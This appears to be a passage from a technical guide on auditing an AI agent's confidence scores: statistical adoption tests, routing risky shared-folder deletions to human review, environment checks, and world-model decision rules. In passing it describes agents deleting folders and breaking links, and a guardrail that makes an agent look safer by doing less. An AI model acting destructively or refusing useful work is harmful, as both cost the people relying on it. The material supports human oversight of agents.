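Adding reasoning traits to topics lowered the Brier score by between 4.5% and 15.0%. But most of the total improvement on every dataset came from ordinary recalibration, so that should come first. Groups then help only if they add information about errors. This may partly explain the small gains in the tables of personal data, where Hansen and colleagues chose groups because they mattered for fairness, not because they predicted errors.

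### Deciding whether to adopt a correction

A correction that looks good on the records used to fit it may still be worse than the original score. Dey and colleagues therefore include an adoption test in RADAR, which uses graded outcomes to compare the old and new scores on the same held-out prompts. The test works like a series of bets that the new score is better.

1. Fix the new score before looking at the comparison outcomes.
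2. For each prompt, calculate D, the squared error of the new score minus that of the old one.
3. Start with a stake of 1 and multiply it after each prompt by 1 − s × D / B. Here s is the fraction at risk and B is the largest difference possible. If the correction changes any confidence by at most δ, then B = δ(2 − δ).
4. Do this for five values of s between 0.05 and 0.9, and average the final stakes.
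5. Adopt the new score if the average reaches the number of candidate scores divided by the acceptable chance of a false adoption. For one candidate and a 5% chance, that is 1 / 0.05 = 20. If several candidates pass, adopt the one with the lowest average squared error.

The stake grows when the new score does better. If the new score is no better on average, the expected stake never exceeds 1, so the chance that it reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

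For the spillover correction from 0.90 to 0.40, δ is 0.50 and B is 0.75. The correction lowers the squared error of a wrong prediction by 0.65 and raises that of a right one by 0.35. With one prediction per task, 25 spillover records with 15 errors give an average stake of about 10, which is too low to adopt the correction. With 35 records and 21 errors, the average is about 30, which is high enough. The operator should sample the slice directly, because the correction doesn't change the confidence of records outside it, so those records leave the stake unchanged.

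Dey and colleagues replayed the test on 47,400 allocations of stored answers. In 42.95% of allocations, the test adopted a score that was better on separate test prompts, compared with 15.09% for a more conservative test based on the empirical Bernstein inequality. These figures don't measure how often the corrections themselves succeed, because a test can also decline a score when there is too little evidence. The researchers detected no false adoptions on the test prompts. Most of the adopted scores used inputs beyond the original confidence, which supports adding an input where possible.

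Another model's estimates of correctness can't replace the graded outcomes. In one simulation, the new score's squared error was 0.0004 higher than the old score's, but it appeared to be 0.0028 lower when a model with a constant bias estimated correctness.

The test checks only the average, so a correction can pass it and still increase the error in some groups. In another experiment, Dey and colleagues adapted a confidence score to harder mathematics problems, and the squared error for Llama fell by 0.0063 overall but rose by 0.0046 on pre-algebra. Before adopting a correction that affects several groups, an auditor should also check that it doesn't increase the error in any important group.

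### Sending the group to review

Review can catch errors that a corrected score only reveals. The next table shows the results of review in the running example, assuming reviewers recognise every error. Total cost counts each missed error as 1 and each review as either 0.1 or 0.3.

| Predictions reviewed | Reviews | Errors exposed | Errors missed | Total cost at 0.1 | Total cost at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
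| None | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 500 at random | 500 | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Spillover | 500 | 300 | 700 | 750 | 850 |
| Spillover and named-object | 2,000 | 600 | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 3,000 |

Reviewing the 500 riskiest records finds 300 of the 1,000 errors, six times as many as reviewing 500 at random. The original score can't distinguish these records, even after rescaling, because every prediction has the same score.

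A review is worthwhile when the chance of error is higher than the cost of a review divided by the cost of a missed error. The operator's confidence threshold of 0.70 therefore makes sense if a review costs 0.3 times as much as a missed error. If mistakes on spillover actions do more damage than others, the threshold for those actions should be higher.

The count of 300 also depends on the operator recognising spillover actions in advance. If 100 of the 500 selected records were read-only actions, reviewers would find about 245 errors. Reviewers also need the relevant evidence, because someone who sees only the forecast "twelve files disappear and nothing else changes" cannot know about the links.

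Lowering prediction error doesn't always improve review decisions. Raising the confidence of read-only actions from 0.90 to 0.95 reduces squared error, but it changes no decisions when the threshold is 0.70. A small change near the threshold, however, can change many decisions. In one of Dey and colleagues' experiments, the rule accepted answers with a confidence of at least 0.90. Their repair lowered Qwen's highest confidence from 0.900015 to 0.899516, and the share of answers accepted without review dropped from 73.0% to zero.

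In a further comparison, with review thresholds chosen from graded outcomes, the original score gave a lower average cost than the repaired score in 23 of 24 settings. An operator who cares mainly about review should therefore compare the total costs of the possible review rules on held-out tasks, as well as the scores' squared errors.

### Checking the environment before acting

Sometimes the agent can look up the missing fact itself. Before deleting a folder, for example, it can ask the drive which documents link to it. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, tested a system called EnvProbe that does this for an agent's beliefs about its environment, such as whether a tool is available or a door is locked. At each step, it scores every belief on four signals:

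- how important the belief is to the task;
- whether the next action depends on it;
- how long ago the agent last checked it;
- how uncertain the agent says it is.

If the highest total exceeds a threshold and the agent has checks left, it checks that belief and plans again. Each check uses one of a limited number of steps.

On tasks where tools depended on one another, 43.1% of the agent's beliefs were correct at the end with EnvProbe, compared with 31.3% when the agent checked at fixed intervals. The share rose to 48.8% when stated uncertainty was left out, and to 49.1% when only importance and dependency were used. But leaving out stated uncertainty also reduced task success from 20.5% to 8.2%, which suggests that the agent used too many of its steps for checking.

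Stated uncertainty by itself was a poor trigger for checking beliefs. In tasks involving navigation and object locations, agents that checked whatever they were least sure of ended with 30.3% of their beliefs correct, compared with 30.7% for agents that checked at fixed intervals. In a second comparison, the figure for the same rule was 35.2%, below the 38.7% for agents that never checked. The exact numbers are uncertain because the two figures for the rule differ, but it did not outperform the alternative in either comparison. All the experiments used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, in simplified environments.

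Song and Cai also point out that, with any model, a rule that checks only uncertain beliefs misses confident errors. If an agent is highly confident in 8 of its 10 wrong beliefs, the rule can find at most two. In a confirmed silent failure, the agent is by definition confident, so every case in the group, such as any deletion in a shared folder, should trigger a check whatever the agent's confidence.

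### Following a world model only when the gain is large enough

Some agents use a world model to choose between actions. An inaccurate prediction does no harm there if the better action still comes out ahead, while a small error can reverse a close decision. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, therefore compare the predicted benefit of changing the agent's original action with the possible error in that prediction:

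margin = predicted gain − bound on world-model error − allowance for estimation error.

The agent changes its action only if the margin is positive. Suppose the world model predicts that archiving a folder instead of deleting it would raise the chance of success by 0.20. If the error bound is 0.12 and the allowance is 0.05, subtracting both leaves a margin of 0.03, so the agent archives the folder. If the predicted gain were only 0.15, the margin would be −0.02, so the agent would keep its original action and the system would mark the comparison for further checking.

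The error bound comes from earlier cases where both the predicted and the actual gain are known. In small simulated worlds, the rule reduced how often following the world model did harm, from 5.10% of requests to 0.30%. The researchers then tested the rule on three tool-calling benchmarks, where a world model suggested changes to an agent's tool calls. The table shows average task success for two agents.

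| Rule | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the world model | 63.5% | 74.0% |
| Always follow it | 50.8% | 50.7% |
| Confidence rule | 68.7% | 72.5% |
| Consistency rule | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Dual-Frontier | 91.6% | 92.0% |

All the rules filtered the same suggestions, so the differences in results come from which suggestions each rule kept. On BFCL, one of the benchmarks, the confidence rule cut Qwen3-8B's success rate from 76.4% to 35.0%, so relying on confidence was much worse than ignoring the world model.

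Dual-Frontier's guarantee can hide a bad slice. The error bound holds for, say, 95% of requests overall, but the other 5% could all be spillover actions. An operator who knows about a bad slice should calculate a separate bound from cases in that slice.

### Retraining or blocking

Retraining can improve the world model's predictions when a new input isn't enough. Before retraining, an operator should check that better predictions would lead to better actions. Zhu and colleagues prove that an operator can't always tell this from logs of an agent's ordinary behaviour, because the logs don't show what untried actions would have led to.

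Suppose an agent predicts that both deleting and archiving a folder would break links, then deletes the folder and breaks them. If archiving would have preserved the links, an accurate world model would have led the agent to the better choice. If archiving would have broken them too, and the only good option was to ask the folder's owner, which the agent never considered, then the prediction was right and the agent's way of making decisions needs to change. The log records only the deletion, so it looks the same in both cases, but trying the archive action in a sandbox would tell them apart. In 400 pairs of simulated worlds built to have identical logs, targeted tests like this raised the accuracy of identifying the cause from 50.25%, about chance, to 100%.

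If the world model is at fault, the training examples should include both successes and failures from the group. A model trained only on deletions that broke links may learn to predict broken links for every deletion. The operator should also set aside some tasks from the group to test the new model.

Blocking suits rare actions with severe, irreversible effects. It can make an agent look safer just because the agent does less, as the reversed guardrail did, so the operator should report task completion alongside the number of prevented errors. A narrower restriction is often enough, such as letting the agent move linked folders to a recoverable bin but not delete them permanently. Blocked actions produce no new outcomes, so without sandbox replays the operator won't find out when the block is no longer needed.

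### When to repeat the audit

An audit covers one agent with particular tools and instructions in a particular environment, so any of the changes below can make its results out of date.

| Change | What may shift | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Predictions and confidence everywhere | Overall calibration, all confirmed groups and a new search |
| Tool | The effects of the same command | Groups that use the tool |
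| Prompt | How the agent plans and reports confidence | Overall calibration, then all confirmed groups |
| Environment | Permissions, users and the mix of tasks | Groups defined by environment or reach |
| A repair that changes the agent's choices | Which actions the agent takes | Actions that have become more common |

Corrections can stop working when the data change. Tax and colleagues warn that MCGrad's safeguards may not be enough when the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes, because the held-out data used to decide when to stop training come from before the change. Fedorova and colleagues found that each of their corrected scores worked best on the benchmark it came from, although the scores based on reasoning traits also transferred well to the other benchmarks.

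Successfully correcting a confidence score can change the agent's behavior, which can make the corrected score wrong. Suppose again that the 200 correct spillover predictions all concern private folders and the 300 wrong ones all concern shared folders. A confidence of 0.40 matches the average accuracy across the two groups. If the agent responds to the low score by leaving shared folders alone, only the predictions about private folders remain. These are all correct, so 0.40 is now 60 points too low and leads to needless reviews for the operator.

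The agent may also switch to actions the first audit barely covered. If it starts moving 300 folders a month instead of deleting them, and the original records contain only 20 moves, the audit provides little evidence about moves.

A repeat audit can reuse the frozen group definitions and a fixed set of test tasks to compare the old and new versions. It also needs fresh tasks and a new search, because a fixed set can't reveal failures that the change introduced. Environments can change without notice, so operators should keep grading a small random sample of confident predictions between audits, plus extra records from the groups that failed before. None of this work tests how often to sample. A reasonable starting point is to make the sample large enough to detect the smallest drop in accuracy that would change a decision, and to repeat the full audit when such a drop appears.
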